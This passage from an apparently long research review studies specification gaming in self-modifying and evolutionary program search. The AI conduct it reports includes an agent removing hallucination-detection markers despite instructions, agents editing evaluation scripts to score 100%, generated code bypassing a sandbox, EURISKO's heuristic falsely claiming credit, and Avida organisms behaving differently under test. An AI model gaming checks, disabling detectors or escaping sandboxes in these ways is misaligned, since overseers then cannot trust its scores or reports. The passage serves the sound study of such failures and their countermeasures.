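Their experiments also show how much one sentence in a prompt can matter. One problem was to build a certain kind of set from as few points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only modest savings. When the researchers added that a much smaller set was possible, it immediately found much better constructions. That hint was true and came from humans, but an evolved prompt could have a similar effect if it stated that an exploit's score was achievable.

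None of this establishes that an adaptive operator caused the cheating. Georgiev and colleagues ran two sets of controlled comparisons, both on a mathematical problem where cheating was not at issue. In the first, they varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20. More threads produced good results sooner but used more model calls in total. In the second, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. They did not compare evolving prompts with fixed ones or measure exploits in either set. They describe letting AlphaEvolve adapt its own search strategy as a future step.

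The people running these searches also adapted. Georgiev and colleagues got better at writing prompts and evaluators over time, and usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) treats designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics as part of the mathematician's job. If users fix an evaluator whenever they notice cheating, the exploit rate in published runs depends on their repairs as well as on the variation operator.

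## What happens when a program rewrites the code that produces its successors?

In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes each program's successors, and a program only has to score well to stay in the database. In some other systems, each candidate contains the code that creates its successors, so it is also a variation operator. Such a candidate can spread because it does the task well, because its successors do, or because it distorts the record of what it has produced.

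### Earning credit without producing better candidates

If every scheduling program contained an editing routine that wrote its offspring, a program could still spread by dropping jobs. But it could also game the operator credit without changing any schedule.

The simplest method is for a program to copy itself exactly. Suppose every program writes two offspring per generation, and the search discards any that crash. If half of all edits cause a crash, a program that edits its code leaves one survivor on average, so its lineage stays the same size. An exact copier leaves two, so if the population had room, its lineage would grow 1,024-fold in ten generations, although none of the copies would schedule jobs any better than the original.

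A similar pressure drove mutation rates toward zero in Avida. But an editing routine can do much more than a mutation rate. It could record itself as the source of improvements that other programs made, or alter the log that the search uses to calculate credit. The evaluator might still score every schedule correctly, so an auditor who checked only the schedules would find nothing wrong.

Lee Spector ran into the copying problem in autoconstructive evolution, a method from the early 2000s in which programs construct their own offspring. The method needed a rule against cloning because programs that only copied themselves could otherwise take over the population. Such a rule does not guarantee useful variation, since a program could satisfy it by changing a number that has no effect.

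### The heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University, was an early program that worked on its own methods. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operator has often succeeded, try to generalize it". The heuristics produced new concepts and new heuristics, so they were both candidates and variation operators. Each had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been, and EURISKO generally gave priority to those with a higher worth.

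Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a heuristic called H59, one of the first that the program created. Its worth quickly rose to 999, and at first nobody could see why. It turned out that whenever EURISKO made a highly valued conjecture, H59 falsely added its own name to the list of discoverers. The conjectures themselves could still be good.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. In the end, he put a small part of the code in a protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify.

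EURISKO also found loopholes of the more familiar kind. Lenat used it to design fleets for a tournament of Traveller, a war game with hundreds of pages of rules. The program simulated battles between fleets, worked out which differences had helped the winner, and turned them into heuristics that guided later mutations. It found one loophole in the rule that a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that 100 remained after the first hit and the ship could still fight.

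EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament, and the organizers changed the rules. Many of its best designs became illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still worked. One was to choose a nearly extreme value for each feature of a ship. This quickly led to a ship with almost no defenses. That ship was a key part of the fleet that won in 1982.

This is an early hint that an optimized operator can help a search recover after a patch, but it is far from a controlled test. Lenat did not report how a version without the learned heuristics would have performed under the new rules. He also reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the first win and EURISKO with 40%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise emphasizes how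 much the program depended on its user to evaluate and prune its ideas. Since Lenat's goal was to win the tournament, these designs count as specification gaming only if we take realistic naval combat as the true objective.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves under test

In one case from Avida, the trait under test was the ability to produce successors. Lehman and colleagues recount how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop Avida's digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent.

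Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. The organisms adapted by sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying and sometimes skipping them, so an organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

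As in the carbon-atom search, ordinary mutation and selection are enough to explain both exploits.

### An outer loop that brings out an exploit

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a controlled comparison of learners that could improve their results in a way their designers did not intend, by changing the data they would receive later. The comparison tested whether an outer loop would make the learners more likely to do this.

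Their outer loop was population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, including their settings and all they have learned. It then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

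| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always increases the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round but reduces it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to consider only its current reward, so the intended behavior was to defect. Cooperating counts as the exploit because the learner gives up reward now to get more later.

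Learners without the outer loop almost never settled on cooperation, but they often did with population-based training and a large population. The table helps explain why, since a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5. A comparison at the end of an interval therefore favors the cooperator, even though the current reward favors defecting in every round. Larger populations made the exploit more common because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. Shorter intervals also made it more common because they gave the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

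The result was similar when the learner had to predict two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so the best predictions were zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict in the next step. With the outer loop, learners often made worse predictions in the current step, which made later data easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues could largely prevent both exploits by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so each inherited another learner's previous choice. With this swapping, if half the learners cooperate and half defect, a cooperator earns −0.5 on average and a defector earns 0, so the outer loop favors defectors. However, with ten learners and the shortest interval, cooperation could still reach 20%.

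They also simulated a news service that recommends articles and learns to predict what users will click. Every recommendation shifted users' interests toward the recommended topic. Over 20 runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount. Its speed doesn't fully explain this, because when population-based and ordinary training were compared at the same accuracy, users had changed more under population-based training at accuracies above 60%, though less below 60%. Moving the learners between environments did not solve the problem here.

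#### How well this tests the question

These experiments come close to a controlled test of whether an outer loop encourages gaming, because the inner learner, reward and environment stay the same. They are a weaker test of whether optimizing the variation operator encourages gaming, because the main comparison adds two things at once. Population-based training tunes the learning rate, which affects how learners change, but it also selects and copies the learners themselves.

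One control experiment suggests that the exploit could arise without tuning the operator, as long as the outer loop took later rewards into account. Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop that adjusted the learners' parameters directly to raise their total reward over an interval. The exploit appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

An exploit could also appear without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that keeps making the same choice usually cooperates after it has just cooperated, so its estimates can confuse the benefit of the current choice with that of the previous one.

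Both small tests also contained a single, easily found exploit that the researchers had planted. The tests show that an outer loop can favor an exploit that the inner loop ignores, but not how quickly an adaptive search would discover an unknown loophole in a complicated evaluator.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea of self-modification to coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, which includes its tools and its procedure for working through a task. Changing this code is itself a coding task, so the agents can do it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a cycle with five steps:

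1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents with high benchmark scores and few existing children.
2. The parent analyzes the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The system tests the child on a few coding tasks and continues with more if the child can still edit code.
5. A working child joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

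The agents cannot change how the system maintains the archive or picks parents.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that solves more benchmark tasks is also better at improving its own code, which the system does not measure directly. This is plausible for agents that solve the tasks as intended, but an agent that gamed the benchmark would also write more successors, even if its edits were no better than before.

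A later system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants, because an agent's own success rate is a poor predictor of theirs (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*). An ancestor can therefore get credit for a descendant's exploit. Suppose an agent and its four children each solve 20 of 50 tasks, a pooled rate of 40%. If one child hardcodes the answers to all 50, the pooled rate rises to 52%. The family would then rank above an honest one that solves half of its tasks.

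#### Higher scores, and evidence that some of the gain is real

In 80 iterations, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its success rate from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents solve tasks in existing Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts and chooses the best.

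Much of the SWE-bench gain was probably not specific to that benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. Its code also raised the SWE-bench success rate of a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, only 4.5 percentage points more than the starting agent.

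Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing. Its scores rose at first but soon leveled off, and the self-editing version overtook it. A study of gaming would need the same control, but Zhang and colleagues compared only scores, not exploits. Repeating the experiment often enough to compare rare exploits would take a long time, because a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

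#### The agent that removed the markers

A separate experiment did produce an exploit. The agents' language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without using any tool. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to solve this problem.

To detect these hallucinations, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in text written by the language model, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding hallucinations and, once no hallucinations remained, up to 1 more for actually using tools. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

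Agent 96 scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had added better records of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting fake tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector could no longer find imitated markers, so it reported no hallucinations, but the model could still invent tool calls.

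The exploit was possible because the evaluator relied on evidence from code that the agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents. They report that such gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no rates. They also did not repeat the experiment with a fixed editing agent, which could have removed the markers just as easily. If the system numbers agents in order of creation, the legitimate partial solution came before the exploit.

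### Making the modification procedure editable

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making its whole modification procedure editable. Each hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which decides how to change the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, so the search can improve its own method of making changes.

This could make both kinds of gaming easier to repeat. For example, after the score rose because the markers were removed, a meta agent might adopt "change the log format" as a general instruction and apply it to all its successors. Hyperagents can also work outside coding, where operator credit is harder to assign. An agent that is good at reviewing scientific papers may not be better at editing programs, so its score is weaker evidence about its meta agent. These risks are inferences from the design.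 Iacob and colleagues also consider such systems exposed to reward hacking because the evaluation criteria stay fixed. In their own system, evaluators evolve with the agents.

In the Self-Taught Optimizer, a language model rewrites its own program for improving code. Zelikman and colleagues found that the system sometimes produced code that bypassed the sandbox meant to restrict it.

### Hardcoded repairs that did not transfer

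*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested the Darwin Gödel Machine on new tasks, using the code that Zhang and colleagues had released. In one of the benchmarks, SecRepoBench, agents fill in missing code in C and C++ projects. The completed program has to pass functional tests and withstand a known attack. For these runs, Yu and colleagues combined the two requirements into a single score.

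The search repeatedly produced agents with features of the search tasks hard-coded. One agent assumed every bug made a program read past the end of a block of memory while decoding a particular text format. Another had a list of fixes that only made sense for programs that wrote past the end of a block. A third assumed the program had reserved slightly too little memory for text in another format. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks for the search to keep these agents.

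Yu and colleagues then tested the selected agents on two sets of held-out tasks. One set contained the same families of crashes as the search tasks, and the other contained unfamiliar ones. The table gives the share of tasks on which the code was both functional and secure, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crashes | New tasks, unfamiliar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
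| Starting agent | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 13.3 percentage points on the search tasks, but only 3.3 on new tasks with familiar crashes, and it lost 3.4 on new tasks with unfamiliar ones. Each set had 30 tasks, so a change of about 3.3 points is one task. The results suggest that the gain didn't transfer, but not that the agents became clearly worse. The pattern was similar on BaxBench, where agents write the server side of web applications. The success rate rose from 42.9% to 57.1% on the search tasks. The starting agent also scored 42.9% on both held-out sets, and the rate rose to 50.0% on one and fell to 39.3% on the other.

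Yu and colleagues classify the hardcoding as a soft form of reward hacking. It is closer to overfitting in the sense used here, because the repairs could be correct for the search tasks and did not depend on a missing check. So the held-out loss is a poor estimate of how much the search exploited its evaluator.

The loss also can't be attributed to self-editing, because Yu and colleagues did not run the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed editing agent on these benchmarks. They also tested Meta-Harness, a method that repeatedly summarizes results and rewrites the whole agent. When it optimized both requirements, its security gain on SecRepoBench fell from 16.6 points on the search tasks to 3.3 on tasks with unfamiliar crashes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's fell from 20.0 to zero. On BaxBench, however, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept a slightly larger share of its gain than Meta-Harness.

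#### Countermeasures in Harmony Harness

Yu and colleagues' Harmony Harness stores general methods separately from benchmark-specific ones. Its "generalize" operator looks for misplaced items. If a general method contains a fact about the benchmark, such as a fixed file path, the operator either rewrites the method to look up the fact at run time or moves the fact to the benchmark-specific part. A language model also reviews each edit for overfitting. It sees the edit and a diagnosis, but not the detailed failure records, because those could make almost any edit look justified.

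Yu and colleagues saw no hardcoding of this kind in their own runs and credit the generalize operator for its absence. Their direct test of the operator was small and did not measure hardcoding. On six search tasks, adding the operator let the best agent solve one more task in each of two settings.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the design of an operator affects how well gains transfer. Yu and colleagues kept the goal, budget and starting agent the same and changed only how the edits worked. The starting agent solved 43.3% of held-out tasks. The search produced an agent that solved 35.0% when each edit rewrote the whole agent, and one that solved 58.3% when tools were edited separately from skills and control logic. A language model outside the agents wrote the edits in both versions, so a search can lower held-out performance even when agents don't edit themselves.

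Harmony Harness also saves a copy of its scoring files before each edit and restores them afterward, and it runs each evaluation in a container without network access. Yu and colleagues tested a version of their system without the container and the restored files. The agent edited the evaluation script, and its score rose to 100% on every measure. Lenat had faced a similar problem with H59, and his protected layer served the same purpose as the restored files.

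However, protecting the scoring files was not enough. In another variant of Harmony Harness, the language model that wrote the edits could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any edit that did not lower the functional score. With all the protections in place, the search score again reached 100% for both function and security, but inspection showed that the code was not secure. The variant changed both the feedback and the rule for accepting edits, so it does not show which change mattered more.

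## Does training the generator find more loopholes than searching with a fixed model?

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Harmony Harness could rewrite the code around a language model, but the model stayed the same. A search can also train the model on the scores of the candidates it generates. The model may then propose different programs even if the prompt, examples and surrounding code have not changed.

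Several systems train the generator, and this usually raises their scores. The most direct evidence about loopholes comes from SocioHack, a study that compared trained and fixed models over the same number of attempts. The trained models found more loopholes in real rules, but had no advantage where the researchers had planted the loopholes.

### How a weight update changes the operator

A language model assigns a probability to every program it could write in response to a prompt. These probabilities determine which edits are common and which are rare, so they make up the variation operator. A typical reinforcement learning update changes them in four steps:

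1. The model writes a group of candidates from the same prompt.
2. The evaluator scores each one.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average score from each candidate's score. The result is the candidate's advantage.
4. The training code adjusts the weights so that candidates with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

In its simplest form, the change in the weights θ is

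Δθ = η × average of [A(c) ∇ log p(c)]

Here A(c) is the advantage of candidate c, p(c) is its probability, and η is the learning rate. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log p(c) makes c more likely. The same weights produce every program, so an update also affects programs the model has never written. If training makes the model more likely to leave jobs out, readers can't detect that change by reading a prompt.

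An exploit can also cause training to make good honest programs less likely. Suppose the model writes 64 scheduling programs. One drops five jobs and scores 50, one finds the perfect schedule and scores 6.67, and the other 62 score 6.25. The average is 6.94, so the program that found the perfect schedule has an advantage of −0.27. The update makes that program less likely, even though it is the best honest one in the group.

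*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) compares a trained operator with a frozen one. One model proposes reward functions for training another. When the researchers froze the proposing model and kept the rest of the computation the same, its proposals did not improve over seven rounds.

### Searches that train their generator

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) tests SOAR, a method that alternates between searching for programs with a language model and training the model. The tests use ARC, a set of puzzles where a program has to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs and makes 3,000 attempts to repair them, and SOAR trains it on a selection of the results. The model can also learn from failures, because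 a program with the wrong output is still a correct solution to a different puzzle. The smallest model solved 14.25% of the test puzzles with search alone and 36.25% with SOAR.

When SOAR trains on the test puzzles, it selects programs by how well they reproduce the visible examples. A program that just stored those examples would get a perfect score, so training could make such programs more common. But ARC scores the final answers against hidden grids, so stored examples alone can't explain the improvement.

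In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained the model during the search and compared this with searching without training on several mathematical problems. With a small model, the average circle-packing score reached 2.35 after 200 training steps, compared with 2.10 after 600 steps without training. They then froze the trained model and tried it on other problems, where it did better on average than the original model. They did not count exploits in any of these comparisons.

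Training could also teach the model to memorize a strong program from the database and resubmit it, much like the exact copiers in autoconstructive evolution. ThetaEvolve therefore penalizes any program that matches a stored one.

The flawed evaluator that the paper describes belonged to AlphaEvolve, whose models stay fixed. In one problem, the goal is to keep a curve's values close to zero. The evaluator took the largest value and then removed its sign, so it would judge a curve with values of 1 and −3 by the 1 instead of the −3. Under the correct formula, AlphaEvolve's result of 1.4557 becomes substantially worse. An earlier result of 1.4581 has the same flaw, so this case doesn't show that AlphaEvolve was unusually good at finding loopholes.

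#### TTT-Discover and the choice of credit rule

TTT-Discover trains a model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning suits this goal poorly because it rewards a good average. TTT-Discover instead weights each candidate by exp(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the best candidates dominate. With β = 2, a candidate that scores one point higher gets about 7.4 times the weight. Because this credit rule is convex, the two-type model predicts that it will favor any rare, large jump. TTT-Discover also adjusts β to limit how far a single update can shift the model's proposals.

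They tested several versions of the system on a task where the goal is to make a graphics-processor program run as fast as possible. Each version had the same number of attempts:

| Model | Starting point for new programs | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Trained with exponential weights | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Frozen | Earlier programs | 2,061 |
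| Trained on the average score | Earlier programs | 1,986 |
| Trained with exponential weights | Earlier programs | 1,203 |

Training made little difference when every attempt started from scratch, and ordinary training added little to reusing earlier programs. Most of the benefit came from combining reuse with the convex rule. If the same holds for exploits, how a search assigns credit matters more than whether it trains its model. But the table has only one result per version, and the experiment did not count exploits.

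The human experts who reviewed TTT-Discover's solutions raised two concerns. The fastest program stored some numbers at reduced precision, which the rules allowed but which could make larger computations unstable. On a biology task, TTT-Discover improved the benchmark score on two datasets it had not trained on, but a reviewer warned that a higher score might not lead to new biological insights. Neither is a clear exploit. On the biology task, OpenEvolve with a fixed model scored 0.70 and 0.71 on the two datasets, close to TTT-Discover's 0.71 and 0.73.

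#### An exploit during training

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports a clear exploit by a model trained for machine-learning tasks and then used in an evolutionary search. During training on difficult tasks, early versions of the model sometimes shuffled the sample answers supplied with a task and submitted them as a solution. This earned a low reward, which then stopped rising. The exploit could persist because honest attempts rarely earned more.

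*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger model writes the solutions. A person could read the small model's suggestions before they became code, so they might be easier to audit than changes inside the larger model.

### Four methods with 60 attempts each

SocioHack contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) created 32 of them by taking real rules and removing amendments that regulators had made to close loopholes. The removed amendments served as an answer key. Another 20 systems are synthetic and contain planted loopholes. The last 20 are versions of the synthetic systems with the same structure, set in invented worlds.

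The model reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan to earn a high score. The prompt doesn't ask it to look for loopholes. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences and calculates the score. Each method gets 60 plans per rule system:

- Reinforcement learning writes six plans in each of ten rounds and updates the model after every round. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch and adds it to the next prompt.
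- Iterative prompting also adds patches to the prompt, but never updates the model.
- One-pass sampling writes all its plans without seeing any patches.
- Evolutionary prompting has a fixed model combine and mutate high-scoring plans.

Recall is the percentage of known amendments whose loopholes at least one plan exploited. Precision is the percentage of discovered strategies that match a known amendment.

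| Method | Precision, historical | Recall, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 90.85% | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| One-pass sampling | 84.34% | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 78.73% | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | 79.32% | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning had the highest recall and precision on the historical rules and was level with evolutionary prompting on the synthetic ones. It trailed one-pass sampling by 8.5 points and evolutionary prompting by 7.4 on the fictional ones.

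The historical results suggest that training finds more loopholes, but they are weaker evidence that it finds the first one sooner. The first strategy that reinforcement learning discovered covered 44.4% of the amendments on average, compared with 43.4% for evolutionary prompting. After five strategies, reinforcement learning had covered 57.2% and evolutionary prompting 50.3%. The methods are compared by number of strategies rather than number of plans, so these results don't show how much of the budget each had used.

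A single strategy can also match several amendments. In one rule system, one plan from the trained model matched nine out of ten. Recall could therefore rise because training makes plans broader, even if it doesn't lead the model to new ideas.

#### Survival and transfer

Liu and colleagues tested how well exploits withstood patches by pooling strategies from different methods and closing the most common remaining loophole in each of five rounds. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived much longer than those from evolutionary prompting. But closing a strategy's loophole on its own took about the same number of patches for both methods. The reinforcement learning strategies may have survived longer partly because they had less in common with the others in the pool.

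In the transfer test, a model trained only on historical rules had over 15 points more recall on the synthetic and fictional systems than models trained directly on those systems. It also had higher recall than every fixed-model method. This suggests that training can teach a general tendency to exploit rules, which would make gaming more systematic. However, this model had extra practice on other rule systems, and the 15-point figure is for the best of several saved versions. If the researchers chose that version by its results on the same test systems, the figure overstates the benefit.

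#### Weak defenses, and a question about what training adds

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to restrain training on three of the historical rule systems, where the model's recall averaged 70% without any defense:

| Change to training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Much less random plans | 57% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 67–73% |
| Entropy regularization, which controls how varied the outputs are | 63–73% |
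| Resetting the trained weights every three steps | 67% |

The strongest defense made the plans less random, which also narrows legitimate exploration. Its effect was small in absolute terms. Each system appears to have about ten amendments, based on the recall figures, so the drop in recall from 70% to 57% means missing about four more amendments out of 30. In a separate test on all the historical systems, multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but hardly changed recall.

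The weight resets repeatedly erased what the model had learned, yet recall fell by only about one amendment in 30. This raises a question about the main finding, because much of the model's success on these three systems may have come from its original knowledge, the growing list of patches or a few recent updates.

### Why training had no advantage on planted loopholes

Liu and colleagues point out that each planted system concentrates on a few loopholes, so recall levels off early. Real rules contain more separate weaknesses, which leaves more to find after the first patches.

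A simple calculation supports part of this explanation. If 5% of a fixed model's plans would exploit a certain loophole, 60 plans have a 95% chance of including at least one that does, so training can hardly improve on that. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is only 6%, but the model has little to learn from until such a plan appears. With only 60 plans, training should help most when learning to exploit common loopholes makes the model more likely to find rarer ones.

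The patches themselves may also lower recall. One-pass sampling can keep trying variations on the same planted loophole, some of which may match additional items in the answer key, while methods that see patches have to look for a different loophole. Iterative prompting, which uses patches without training, had recall about 10 points lower than one-pass sampling on the fictional systems and 11 points lower on the historical ones, but slightly higher on the synthetic ones.

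Iterative prompting is the closest control for weight training because it starts from the same model and also sees patches. Reinforcement learning scored 18.4 points higher than iterative prompting on historical rules, 5.5 higher on synthetic ones and 1.2 higher on fictional ones. Training may therefore have helped slightly on the planted loopholes, but not enough to offset the advantage one-pass sampling got on the fictional systems by ignoring patches.

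In the historical comparison, the first strategy found with reinforcement learning already covered 12.5 points more of the answer key than the first found with iterative prompting. If both strategies came from the first round, before any weight update, training can't explain that part of the gap.

Training can also make a model's outputs less varied. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a known problem in which reinforcement learning makes the best of many samples worse, even if a typical sample improves. A method that draws all 60 plans from the original model avoids this. But the trained model in SocioHack did not just repeat itself. On the fictional systems, 32.6% of its distinct strategies matched nothing in the answer key, compared with 10.8% for evolutionary prompting. Some of these may be unworkable, but others may be real loopholes that the designers had not planted, in which case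 recall would understate what training found.

None of these explanations accounts for all the results. The fictional systems have the same structure as the synthetic ones, yet one-pass sampling's recall was 16 points higher on the fictional systems, while reinforcement learning's barely changed. The wording of the rules or chance could be responsible. Each set has only 20 systems, so going from complete failure to complete success on one system raises the average by 5 points. The results table has no error ranges, and both the 7.5-point lead on historical rules and the 8.5-point deficit on fictional ones could be partly due to chance.

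### How the reward and the judge limit the result

SocioHack's reward differs from the score in an ordinary search. A plan that violates an existing patch earns zero. Any other valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group. Once the system has patched an exploit, repeating it earns nothing, so the model has to find something else.

Most evolutionary searches don't patch their evaluators automatically after each exploit, so an adaptive operator could raise its score by repeating the first exploit, as in the two-type model. SocioHack instead shows what can happen when someone keeps closing loopholes and trains the model on the updated rules. Its results are more relevant to the variety of exploits and recovery after a patch than to the discovery of the first exploit.

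The evaluation also depends heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored the plans, wrote the patches and decided which strategies matched the answer key. It agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 pairs of strategies and amendments. In three of the seven errors, it counted a strategy as an exploit even though it did what the amendment required. Errors like these could affect the precision figures, but would change the ranking only if they were more common for some methods than others.

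Alternatively, training may have taught the model to exploit the simulator rather than the rules. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing the model pairs of plans and asking which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This makes it less likely that the model deliberately targeted the simulator, but reinforcement learning could still favor plans that happen to trigger scoring errors the model can't predict.

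SocioHack compared training with sampling at the same number of plans but not the same total computation, and training takes more computation. Liu and colleagues also trained four other models, which had 46–52% recall on the historical rules. This shows that the behavior isn't specific to one model, but they don't report how those four did without training.

### A rising share of false credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how gaming changed as they trained models to answer questions about medicine and science. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the answer mentions a particular fact. Three stronger models then checked the grades but had no influence on training.

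Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that had gained credit since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three stronger models rejected. With a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the new credit late in training was false.

The share of credits that are false can rise even if the model games the grader no more often. Suppose 100 criteria gain credit early in training, 39 of them wrongly. If the number of false credits stays at 39 but the number of genuine ones falls from 61 to 21, the false share rises to 65%. In this study, training also produced more errors overall, so the share probably rose both because false credits increased and because genuine ones fell. There is little sign that the exploits became more varied as they became more common. The grader kept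 making much the same kinds of errors, accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required content or covered a related topic.

The measure can also count the same criterion more than once, because credit that an answer loses and later regains counts as new again. Borderline false credits might be lost and regained repeatedly, and so be counted more often than solid, genuine improvements, which count only once. This could raise the measured share of false credits even without further learning.

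A fixed-operator control would help separate these explanations. The researchers could have sampled many answers from the untrained model, kept those the weak grader scored highest, and measured how the false share changed as the number of samples grew. Without this control, the study shows that false credit increased during training, but not that training increased it more than a fixed search would have. Each setup also had only one training run, although two larger models showed a similar rise in medicine.

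Training did not always raise the false share. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. But the rubrics were incomplete. In medicine, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

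Search with a fixed model can show a similar pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap caused by reward hacking in coding agents during long searches. The gap persisted with more search, and the most severe cases often got worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides a direct comparison for an older type of evaluator. It compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, where a frozen model writes n answers and the search keeps the highest-scoring one. A "gold" reward model stood in for the true objective. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

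gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, so a frozen model can also push its score too far. The relationship between the evaluator's score and the gold score was similar for both methods. In that setting, training did not make a given score noticeably less trustworthy. It would widen the gap mainly by reaching scores that would take a fixed model far more samples.

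## What do side-by-side comparisons of fixed and adaptive search show?

In SocioHack, Liu and colleagues compared trained and fixed models and counted exploits directly. Other researchers have kept the language model the same and compared fixed with adaptive search rules. Most of them wanted to know which method scores higher, so the evidence about gaming comes mainly from audits and held-out tests of the winning programs.

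### An audit of 600 runs

The largest comparison is the October 2026 study by Oved and colleagues, who measured token use and checked the best programs for exploits. They tested one fixed search method (OpenEvolve) and two adaptive ones (AdaEvolve and EvoX) on five tasks, using GPT-5 mini throughout. Each method had 40 runs of 200 iterations on each task. As a baseline, the model also wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

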